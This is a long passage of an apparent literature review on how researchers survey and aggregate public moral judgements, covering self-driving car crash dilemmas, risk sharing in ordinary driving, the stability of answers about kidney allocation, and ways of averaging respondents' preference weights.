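The two roles are hard to separate completely. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) had participants judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants' preferred outcome depended strongly on which position they were given, and they tended to protect themselves even when there were clearly more people on the other side. A survey meant to capture the citizen's view should therefore probably put respondents in the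 observer's position, or in every position in turn.

### Replacing certain death with risk

In the Moral Machine, everyone the car did not spare was certain to die. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) used probabilities of serious injury instead. Participants programmed a car either to drive into a wall, endangering the driver, or to continue towards five pedestrians.

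When the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, most participants chose the wall, but fewer did so as that risk rose from 10% to 90%. Choosing the wall would always have minimised the expected number of injuries. With five pedestrians, a 90% risk means 4.5 expected injuries among them, compared with 0.9 for the driver, and the ratio is the same at 10%. The decline therefore suggests that participants gave the driver's safety extra weight when the risk was high.

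In another experiment, 111 participants set the level of risk to the pedestrians at which the car should switch to the wall. With the driver's risk at 50%, the car would minimise expected injuries by switching once each pedestrian's risk passed 10%. Participants set a higher threshold as the driver's risk rose, but on average it rose by less than one point for every point of risk to the driver. In a further experiment, people were more willing to endanger the driver when they believed other drivers were doing so, which suggests that some of the reluctance in buyer surveys is a fear of being the only one to make the sacrifice.

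Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied ordinary driving rather than emergencies. They surveyed 1,807 Germans, a sample representative by age, gender and region. Each participant saw a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and moved it to where they thought it should drive. The chance of a collision was very small but grew as the car moved closer to either side, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

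The middle position minimised the number of collisions, but not necessarily the number of deaths. Suppose an empty self-driving car passes between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one. Suppose also that moving towards the second car halves the chance of hitting the first and doubles the chance of hitting the second.

| Position, over a billion passes | Collisions with the full car | Collisions with the single driver | Total collisions | Deaths |
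|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Nearer the single driver | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |

On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They did so about equally whether the car was empty or they imagined riding in it, even though riding in it meant accepting a higher risk to themselves. In a follow-up survey, 92% understood that the middle was the safest place for them.

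Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, which may ease the conflict between what people approve of as citizens and what they would buy. This goes a little further than their evidence, because they asked where the car should drive and did not ask what people would buy. Bonnefon's participants had also approved of sacrifice when they imagined themselves in the car, but they were reluctant when asked what they would buy.

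Other surveys suggest that many people want a simple default. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake hard, whether or not this produced the best outcome. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, staying on course was the weakest of the nine preferences. One likely reason is that its visitors knew exactly who would die under each choice. People who are unsure of the consequences have more reason to prefer a predictable rule.

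In the most recent work, *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) gave 274 philosophers short stories about everyday driving. For example, a caring or abusive parent who is driving a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The driver's character, obedience to the rules and the outcome all affected how acceptable the philosophers found the driver's conduct. Philosophers who leaned towards duties, consequences or virtues did not detectably differ in how much weight they gave each factor.

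Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, then tested ethicists and members of the public, using written stories and realistic simulations. Character affected judgements strongly and consistently, while rule-following and outcomes did so less reliably. The 457 ethicists again tended to agree despite holding different theories.

This is good evidence that people can disagree about ethical theory without disagreeing about ordinary driving. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on an allocation rule, because the stories did not involve choosing whom to put at risk for someone else's benefit. The first study had only 37 philosophers in the duty-based group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A self-driving car also has no character in the ordinary sense, although Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may attribute one to it based on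 how it drives.

### Whether crash dilemmas are too rare to matter

A common objection is that crash dilemmas require an unusual combination of circumstances. The car must have lost its brakes but kept its steering, and it must have no safe path. It must also recognise the people in front of it, and Awad and colleagues concede that their assumption of perfect recognition was technologically unrealistic. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sums up the objection in the title of his paper *Never mind the trolley*, which turns to the ethics of mundane driving.

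*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises Nyholm and Smids's related argument that real driving involves uncertain outcomes and continuous decisions, so it is more like managing risk than choosing a victim.

Awad and colleagues reply that society has to agree on an answer however rare the cases are. They are right that the software will do something in such cases. But if the cases are rare enough, "brake and stay in your lane" may be an adequate answer, and writing that rule doesn't require knowing whether the public would rather spare executives or homeless people.

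The stronger reply is that ordinary driving also distributes risk among people. In the table above, moving the car slightly to one side would save 2,500 people in full cars and kill 1,000 more single drivers, although no individual car faces a dilemma. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin makes the same point about how hard to brake, how much distance to keep and how to pass cyclists.

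Krügel and Uhl describe patents from Google and Waymo in which a car compares manoeuvres by multiplying the probability of each bad event by its magnitude and adding up the results. Somebody has to choose those magnitudes, which work much like the weights in a kidney formula. Another Google patent describes a car that moves away from a lorry even if this brings it closer to a small car. These patents show that engineers can write such rules, but not that any car on the road follows them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares the effects of different ways of counting risk in 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning and motorway driving.

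By 2026, self-driving cars were operating in some US cities, as Cecchini and colleagues note, although few were in regular use in Germany, but this doesn't show how often crash dilemmas occur. Awad and colleagues considered the rate extremely hard to estimate for human drivers, because those who die can't report what happened and survivors may not have realised they had a choice. Self-driving cars record what their sensors detect, so their operators could look for crashes in which every available path would have hit someone. Without such a count, the claim that dilemmas are very rare is plausible but unproven. The claim about everyday risk doesn't depend on that count, because every car already has to set its speed and its distance from others.

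The objection therefore applies to using the Moral Machine's weights to drive a car, but not to asking the public how cars should share out risk. Some of the website's findings, such as the preference for saving more lives, may carry over, but others, such as the preference for executives, have no obvious use in deciding how much room to leave a cyclist. Surveys like the one by Krügel and Uhl are closer to what designers need, but each participant judged only one situation. To learn how far people disagree about sharing risk, researchers would have to ask the same person about many situations.

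## Checking whether the recorded disagreement is real

Any method of combining judgements starts from the disagreement recorded in a survey. Some of that disagreement may come from people who would answer differently tomorrow. A survey that forces people to choose between options can also hide a view that most of them share. Researchers have to look for both problems before they combine the judgements, because the combined rule no longer shows where its numbers came from.

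Suppose 100 people are all torn between two patients but lean towards patient A, so that on any given day each has a 70% chance of choosing A and a 30% chance of choosing B. A single survey will record about 30 votes for B, just as it would if 30 people firmly believed that B should come first. Allocating kidneys in proportion to these votes would send some to patients like B to respect a minority view, even though all 100 people lean towards A.

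Asking the same 100 people again shows whether the disagreement is real. If the 30 who chose B the first time really prefer it, nearly all of them will choose it again. If instead everyone has the same 30% chance of choosing B each time, only about nine of those 30 will choose it again, along with about 21 of the other 70.

Political surveys suggest that the problem can be large. In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan reanalysed a survey that asked Americans about 13 political issues in January 2014 and again in late February. About three sevenths of the variation in answers came from instability, another three sevenths from people's stable but individual views, and only one seventh from their position on a single ideological scale. They could not have separated the individual views from the instability using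 only the first round of answers.

### The same kidney choices on ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put the same kidney choices to people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two experiments has usable answers from 52 people. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the questions came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeated questions harder to recognise.

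Stability is the share of a person's answers that match their more frequent choice. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the more frequent choice.

Three of the repeated questions were easy, and over 99% of answers to them matched the person's usual choice. The other three were unstable:

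| Trade-off (the patients' weight also differed) | Answers for the less popular patient | Answers matching the person's usual choice | Estimated stable minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 5 more years of life and has one more dependant; B has waited 2 years longer and could work 20 more hours a week | 37% | 86% | 32% |
| A has one more dependant and has waited 2 years longer; B gains 10 more years and could work 20 more hours | 47% | 86% | 46% |
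| A has waited 4 years longer; B gains 5 more years, has two more dependants and could work 10 more hours | 28% | 88% | 21% |

The last column roughly corrects for people sometimes departing from their usual choice. If they do so at a rate e, and a fraction m of people usually choose the less popular patient, that patient's share of the answers is m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e. Solving for m gives (share − e)/(1 − 2e). This assumes that people who favour either patient depart from their usual choice equally often.

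Most of the disagreement on these questions therefore seems to be real. On the third question, 88% of answers matched the person's usual choice. If everyone had been equally torn, only about 72% would have. But because some people wavered, the minority still looked a third larger than it probably was.

Across both experiments, people departed from their usual choice in 10% to 14% of answers to the questions that divided them, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Even 14% is a lot for a survey that asks each question only once, because two answers from someone who wavers that often will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Only five of the 52 people never wavered on any repeated question.

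Carelessness doesn't explain well why people sometimes departed from their usual choice. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds against six. The number of features that differed between the options didn't seem to matter much either, since all five differed in one of the easy questions.

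Difficulty better explains why some people's answers changed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On the three hard questions, people with a larger gap answered more consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The test is slightly circular, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights.

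This makes people's weights harder to learn, because close calls also reveal the most about how someone trades one feature against another. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, some people said they needed more information to decide and that this information might change their answer. Someone who makes different assumptions about the missing information on different days will give different answers even if her values stay the same.

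### Changed minds and noise

An answer can also change because the person has thought again. Ideally, researchers would take account of that change but disregard changes caused by tiredness or inattention. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell the two apart in a study of 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed on up to eight features, and six questions again appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the question involved several trade-offs.

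Counting how often people depart from their usual answer can't distinguish a changed view from noise. Suppose one person answers a repeated question A, A, A, A, B, B and another answers A, B, A, A, B, A. Both gave their usual answer four times out of six, but the first person seems to have changed her mind, while the second seems unable to decide. Even the first pattern is only weak evidence of a changed view, since four As and two Bs in random order would end with both Bs one time in 15.

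Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They measured how often the predictions of two sessions' models matched, corrected for chance. If the predictions match on 80% of comparisons and would match on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Someone whose answers vary while her models stay the same probably has a steady view and finds some cases close, but if her models also shift, she may be changing her priorities.

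They split the participants at the median on each measure:

| | Steady models | Shifting models |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Wavering answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Because the split is at the median, about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, whatever the overall level of instability. How the groups changed is more useful than that proportion. People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those with unstable answers but stable models kept using many features in much the same way. Those unstable on both measures also used many features, but the importance of each feature kept changing.

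None of this proves which changes researchers should respect. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have tired of reading eight features 60 times per session. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot settle this and call for data on people's reasons.

Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person gives differently each time.

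For the least stable group, the model's error rate also rose as more questions passed since training, and the rise was significant in three of four tests. Random noise around a fixed view would produce a constant error rate, so the increase suggests that some people's priorities, or at least their ways of answering, drifted.

The unstable respondents tended to use more features, so discarding them could remove people who were trying to take everything into account and keep those who looked only at age.

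### People who would rather not choose

A person who thinks that neither patient should come first has a definite view, but if a survey makes her choose, she may pick patient A one day and patient B the next. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They gave 15 kidney allocation questions to 60 Mechanical Turk workers who had to choose a patient and 62 who could also flip a coin.

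The first group cast 149 of its 900 votes, or 17%, for the less popular patient. The second group cast only 74 of its 930 votes, or 8%, for that patient and flipped a coin 275 times. The effect varied greatly between questions:

| Question | Had to choose: more popular, less popular | Could flip a coin: more popular, less popular, flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38, 22 | 31, 5, 26 |
| 4 | 42, 18 | 40, 13, 9 |
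| 10 | 54, 6 | 22, 5, 35 |

On question 1, the minority shrank from 37% to 8% once people could flip a coin. On question 4 the minority mostly remained, so the disagreement there seems real. The near-consensus on question 10 seems doubtful, because although 90% of the first group chose the same patient, more than half of the second group didn't want to choose at all.

Dickerson and colleagues reused 14 of McElfresh's questions to compare people with language models. In their study, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. That is close to the rate among people who had to choose, so it probably includes many answers from people who would rather have flipped a coin.

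McElfresh and colleagues also considered two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A rule based on the forced answers would penalise the other patient for one extra drink a week, which most respondents didn't think should decide the matter.

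Researchers cannot recover the forced-choice result by ignoring the coin flips or by splitting each one equally between the patients. Ignoring them gives the less popular patient 11% of the votes and splitting them gives 23%, compared with 17% when people had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, but they seem to have treated one person's 15 answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty.

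They then tried to model why people flip. Each model assigns a person a utility u for each patient and a personal threshold λ. Each response (choosing A, choosing B or flipping) gets a score S, and its probability is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three responses. To fit the models, the researchers gave a further 132 people 40 random comparisons each. They set aside 26 who never flipped, leaving 106.

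| Flips when ... | Score for choosing A | Score for flipping | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patients are too close | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 29 |
| the patients are very far apart | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × the gap between u(A) and u(B), minus λ | 11 |
| neither patient scores highly enough | u(A) | λ | 8 |
| both patients score highly | u(A) | 2 × the lower of u(A) and u(B), minus λ | 22 |
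| neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 |

A neural network was the best fit for another 30 people, but for the median person it predicted new answers slightly worse than guessing. A standard model with no special account of indecision was the best fit for five people, and random choice was the best fit for one. The model based on researchers' usual assumption, that people flip a coin because the patients are too closely matched, was the best fit for only about a quarter of people.

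The first model in the table also shows how forced choice can produce a false minority. Suppose everyone gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 2, and has a threshold of 1. The scores are 1 for choosing A, −1 for choosing B and 1 for flipping a coin, which give probabilities of 47%, 6% and 47%. If the survey doesn't offer the coin flip and the respondents who would have chosen it pick A or B at random, B's share rises to about 30%. This matches the minority in the opening example, even though every respondent thinks A has the better claim.

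### Equal treatment in crash dilemmas

The Moral Machine also made people choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 Americans and Britons how self-driving cars should treat different groups. Some had to favour one group, while others could also choose equal treatment. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. The forced question had therefore recorded a large majority for saving women and a 12% minority for saving men, even though almost nobody wanted gender to count.

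In another of their surveys, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age and gender. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They pointed out that the first two options described killing someone, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second survey, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell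 by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though it was still 92.6% for gender.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after the 13 dilemmas. Each feature had its own slider, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should not matter. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the midpoint was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, but most still favoured young people, larger groups and pedestrians who crossed legally. Social status was the only feature for which the slider answers clearly differed from the choices people had made in the dilemmas.

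This is good evidence that forced choice alone did not produce the preference for the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which may have drawn people back towards those choices. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among people who had moved the relevant slider, but the starting position may still have influenced those who moved it only a little.

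"Equal treatment" is also vague, because the car still has to hit someone. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) replaced it with three definite rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The 102 participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% for choosing at random and 61% for alternating.

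Comparing these results with Bigman and Gray's shows which views depend on the wording:

| How the survey described the neutral option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 93% | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (average) | 90% | 41% |

People overwhelmingly rejected gender as a basis for choosing, however the question was worded. On age, a majority favoured ignoring it under one wording, but 59% favoured saving the child under another. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole change, but a designer could not safely use any one of these figures to estimate how many people hold the minority view on age.

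### Checks to make before combining answers

The easiest check is to repeat a question. The Moral Machine is a type of survey called a conjoint study. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. In slides for a talk on the same work, King (2025) advises researchers planning a survey to add one repeated question.

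Repeating the question once is enough for a rough version of the earlier correction. If people depart from their usual choice at a rate e, their two answers will differ 2e(1 − e) of the time. If a survey finds a 30% minority and 24% of people change their answer on the repeat, e is about 14% and the corrected minority is about 22%. In the opening example, 42% would change their answer, so e would be 30% and the corrected minority would be zero.

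Asking the same question twice in one session will miss noise that lasts all day, such as a bad mood, and people may remember their first answer. Asking again on another day avoids both problems, but Lauderdale and colleagues point out that with only two sessions, researchers cannot distinguish instability from a real change of opinion. They need at least a third session to see whether a new answer lasts.

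Surveys should also offer a neutral option, preferably more than one. "Flip a coin between these patients" and "this feature should never count" are different judgements. Someone who thinks the patients' claims are equal may still want age to count in the next case, while someone who rejects age altogether will not. An allocation rule can follow the first view by including a lottery and the second by dropping the feature.

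The wording of that option can shift the result by 20 points or more, so different respondents should see different versions, including one that states plainly who will die. A preference that appears under every version is much safer to build into a rule. If a preference reverses, as the one about age did, researchers should find out why before they count anyone as a minority.

The last check is whether groups differ from each other more than one person's choices differ from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues modelled people's choices and found that models of the same person from two different sessions matched on 79.6% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people matched on 73.4%. People therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with other people.

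That comparison exaggerates the problem. Each single-session model used about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise. Even for an artificial respondent who always followed the same rule, models fitted to separate sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time. A fairer test would fit every model to a single session.

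To identify opinion minorities, researchers can group people by their answers from one day and check whether the groups still differ in their answers on another day. The groups will always differ on the answers used to form them, so only the second day's answers can show that the difference is real.

When the groups are known in advance, such as patients and doctors, day-to-day noise largely averages out in a big enough sample. But if one group answers more randomly, all its fitted weights will be smaller, so it may seem to care less about everything. The British kidney survey largely avoided this problem by dividing each weight by the weight on a year of waiting, since random answers shrink both weights by roughly the same proportion.

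## Averaging everyone's judgements into one set of weights

Once researchers have checked which disagreements are real, they still need a single rule, because a kidney can go to only one patient and a car can take only one path. The simplest approach is to average people's judgements into one set of scores or weights and use it to decide every case.

### One score for each kind of patient

Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 choices that their 289 respondents made between pairs of patients. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Each kind of patient gets a positive score p, and the chance that a randomly chosen respondent picks patient i over patient j is

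P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A patient with a score of 3 would beat one with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change these chances, so only the ratios between scores matter.

They illustrate the fitting with three imaginary patients whom 100 people compare in pairs. Of the 100, 63 pick a over b, 72 pick a over c, and 58 pick b over c. With a's score fixed at 1, only the other two scores can be adjusted, and no pair of scores matches all three results exactly. The best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predict 64, 71 and 59 votes.

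These are the scores from the real survey, where "healthy" means having no other major health problems:

| Patient | Score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, healthy | 1.0000 | 94.0% |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 0.2363 | 76.8% |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.1032 | 63.2% |
| 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 0.0700 | 56.1% |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.0357 | 43.5% |
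| 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 0.0241 | 36.3% |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.0113 | 23.6% |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.0028 | 6.4% |

Although the scores only break ties, the simulated exchange matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular.

Eight scores cannot exactly reproduce the results of 28 comparisons. In Freedman's thesis, respondents preferred a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer to a healthy 70-year-old who drank rarely, by 151 votes to 138. The scores imply that 66% would choose the 70-year-old, so he would win the tie. The reversal hardly matters when the vote is that close, but it shows that pooled scores can contradict the direct vote on a pair.

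Respondents in the minority fare worse. In the same counts, 109 of the 289 respondents (38%, compared with the 40% that the scores imply) chose a healthy 70-year-old who drank rarely over a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker. The 30-year-old has the higher score, so he wins every such tie, however small his lead, and those respondents never get their way.

### Why popularity does not measure worth

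The scores measure how likely respondents are to choose one patient over another, but adding them up in a matching makes sense only if they also measure how much it matters to treat each patient. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90% of people choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. People can agree overwhelmingly about a tiny difference, as McElfresh and colleagues found when respondents had to choose between a patient who had three drinks a week and one who had four.

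This can change who gets a kidney. Suppose an exchange can treat either of two pairs of patients. One pair consists of the most popular kind of patient and the least popular. The other consists of two 30-year-olds who drink rarely and have skin cancer in remission. The result depends on which numbers the computer adds up:

| Number used for each patient | Most and least popular | Two 30-year-olds with cancer | Pair treated |
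|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.003 | 0.473 | Most and least popular |
| Logarithm of that score | −5.89 | −2.89 | Two with cancer |
| Share of comparisons won | 100.4% | 153.6% | Two with cancer |
| Equally spaced scores in the same order | 1.993 | 1.998 | Two with cancer |

A patient's score and its logarithm fit the survey equally well. In a Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between the logarithms of their scores, just as it depends on the difference between the scores themselves when researchers calculate them by adding up weighted features. The survey data cannot determine whether to use the score or its logarithm, because respondents never compared two patients with two others.

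Freedman and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, writing that the top score doesn't imply that saving such a patient is over four times as important as saving one of the next kind. To see how much the sizes of the scores mattered, they reran their simulations with the equally spaced scores in the last row of the table, which run from 1 down to 0.993. Each kind of patient was about as likely to get a kidney as before.

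That is reassuring for breaking ties, because many ties are probably between two patients, and only their order matters. It would not apply to a waiting list, where the agency adds points for age or drinking to points for waiting time. The difference between 1.000 and 0.236 could then equal several years of waiting or almost none, depending on how the agency scaled it.

### From 1.3 million voters to one vector

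The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for self-driving cars keeps individuals separate for longer. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairwise comparisons. The Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 of them from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.
2. Learn each voter's preference vector, β. It contains 23 weights for features such as how many girls or doctors would die and whether they were crossing legally. The chance that the voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)). The part in brackets is the voter's lead for x in weighted score, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a lead of 0 into 50% and a lead of 1 into 84%.
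3. Summarise the voters by averaging their vectors, weight by weight. A car has no time in an emergency to consult 1.3 million models, so a computer does this in advance.
4. Vote. The averaged vector implies how often voters would rank the available outcomes in each possible order, and a voting rule picks a winner from those rankings.

The last step seems to require a difficult choice between voting rules, which can produce different winners from the same ballots. Plurality voting counts first places, a Borda count gives points for every position, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each option beats head to head.

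Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here. Their theorem covers any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalizes an outcome for being ranked higher on some ballots. Every such rule accepts the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights as a winner or joint winner.

The proof works because the voters in the last step all share the averaged vector and differ only by random noise. If outcome A has a higher averaged utility than outcome B, every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule that meets the conditions therefore cannot accept B and reject A.

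So the final vote takes place among noisy copies of one average person, and the averaging has already settled whose views prevail. This can reverse the result. In the earlier example, three respondents gave weights of 1, 2 and 9 to drinking rarely. Under the model, the first two would choose patient A about 98% and 84% of the time and the third practically never would, so A would get about 61% of their votes. But the averaged weight of 4 puts patient B one point ahead, and the imaginary electorate gives B 84% of the vote.

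Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged vector's choices with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods gave the same winner 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the test shows that averaging nearly always follows the majority. A voter who is usually in the minority would therefore still usually be outvoted.

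Averaging can also give some voters more influence for no good reason. With 14 answers and 23 weights, there is usually a weight vector that matches every answer a voter gave, and doubling it fits even better because the model then gives those answers a higher probability. Unless the fitting method limits the size of the weights, their size depends on where the software stops. The longest vectors then affect the average most, whether or not those voters felt most strongly.

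Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few for accurate individual models. In simulations with only ten features, their fitted models led to the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. They also suggest summarising the population with several typical voters instead of one. That would keep some of the disagreement, but their theorem would no longer apply, so someone would have to decide how to combine the typical voters.

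### How often the minority gets its way

Feffer and colleagues worked out what averaging does to a minority when everyone answers honestly. Their model has two groups, and the members of each group share a preference vector. All vectors have length 1, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights. The minority makes up a fraction α of the population.

Subtracting the second option's features from the first's gives a difference that can be drawn as an arrow. A person prefers the first option if the arrow is less than 90 degrees from their preference vector. In a plane, the arrows each group favours therefore lie on one side of a line at right angles to its vector.

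If the two groups' vectors are an angle θ apart, so are their dividing lines. The groups disagree about the arrows that fall in the two wedges between the lines. Together the wedges take up 2θ of the full 360 degrees, so if arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree in θ/180 of all cases.

The averaged vector lies between the groups' vectors, at an angle φ from the majority's. By the same reasoning, the rule goes against the majority in φ/180 of all cases, and the minority gets its way in every one of these. Its share of the disputed cases is therefore

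(φ/180) / (θ/180) = φ/θ.

To find φ, point the majority's vector along the horizontal axis. The averaged vector then extends (1 − α) + α cos θ horizontally and α sin θ vertically, so

tan φ = α sin θ / ((1 − α) + α cos θ).

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees, tan φ is 0.3/0.7, which makes φ 23.2 degrees and the minority's share 23.2/90, or 25.8%. The table gives the results for other angles and sizes:

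| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Share won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

The minority gets almost its proportional share when the groups nearly agree, and much less when they disagree about most cases. Its share falls because part of its vector cancels part of the majority's instead of turning the average towards the minority. When the two vectors are 180 degrees apart, the groups disagree about every case and the minority never wins, because its whole vector cancels part of the majority's.

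The minority wins the disputes that the majority finds closest, since these lie just beside the majority's dividing line. One advantage of averaging over a simple vote on each case is that a majority with only a slight preference between two patients gives way to a minority that may have a strong one.

### What happens when people report strategically

People who know how the rule works may report false weights to pull the average towards their real view. Suppose 70% of people care only about age and 30% care only about drinking. If everyone reports their weights honestly, the averaged weights are 0.7 on being young and 0.3 on drinking rarely.

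The majority would rather drinking did not count at all. Its members can get this by reporting a weight of 0.90 on being young and −0.43 on drinking rarely, as though they wanted heavy drinkers to come first. The averaged weights become 0.63 and zero, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority cannot counter this by changing its own report, because its honest report already raises the average weight on drinking rarely as far as it can.

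Feffer and colleagues prove that the larger group can always make the averaged vector match its real view, because it has enough members to offset whatever the minority reports. An equilibrium is a pair of reports such that neither group could do better by changing only its own. If the averaged vector differs from the majority's real view, the majority could do better by changing its report, so the reports are not in equilibrium. At any equilibrium, therefore, every dispute between the groups is settled in the majority's favor.

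An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' real views is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and 138 degrees for a 40% minority. Beyond it, whichever reports the groups give, at least one of them has a reason to change. (This leaves out strategies in which a group picks its report at random.)

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate if they knew the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. That is a lot to know, and nobody would gain noticeably from lying on a website with over a million visitors. Moral Machine visitors also chose between outcomes instead of reporting weights. Lying is a greater danger in a small exercise like the American transplant network's, where many participants had a stake in the result.

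### Replacing the average with a median

A median is less affected by exaggeration than a mean. If three respondents give weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third respondent changes 9 to 900. When each respondent gives several weights, a coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately.

In the two-group model, nobody gains by lying under this rule, but the minority does even worse than under averaging with honest reports. More than half the population shares the majority's vector, so the middle value of every weight is the majority's, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone tells the truth.

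The geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors, gives the same result here because any step away from the majority's vector adds more distance for the majority than it can save for the minority. Feffer and colleagues add that people can sometimes manipulate a geometric median by lying.

In a more varied population, taking the median of each weight separately can produce a rule that nobody wants. If one person counts only age, another only drinking and another only general health, the median of each weight is zero, so the rule cannot choose between any two patients.

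### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The shares in the table assume that the differences between options are spread equally in all directions, which isn't true of real cases. If each feature has only two values, as in the kidney survey, the group that cares only about age and the group that cares only about drinking disagree only when a young heavy drinker competes with an old light drinker. Honest averaging gives age a weight of 0.7 and drinking a weight of 0.3, so the young patient always wins and the minority gets none of the disputed cases, instead of the 25.8% in the table. If most disputes were between patients close in age but far apart in drinking, the minority would win most of them.

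The assumption of equal length also matters, because Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the vectors without rescaling them. If the 30% minority's vectors were 2.33 times as long as the majority's, the two groups would contribute equally to the average, and the minority would win half the disputes at any angle below 180 degrees. Averaging without rescaling also tends to give less influence to people who answer inconsistently, because inconsistency shrinks their fitted weights.

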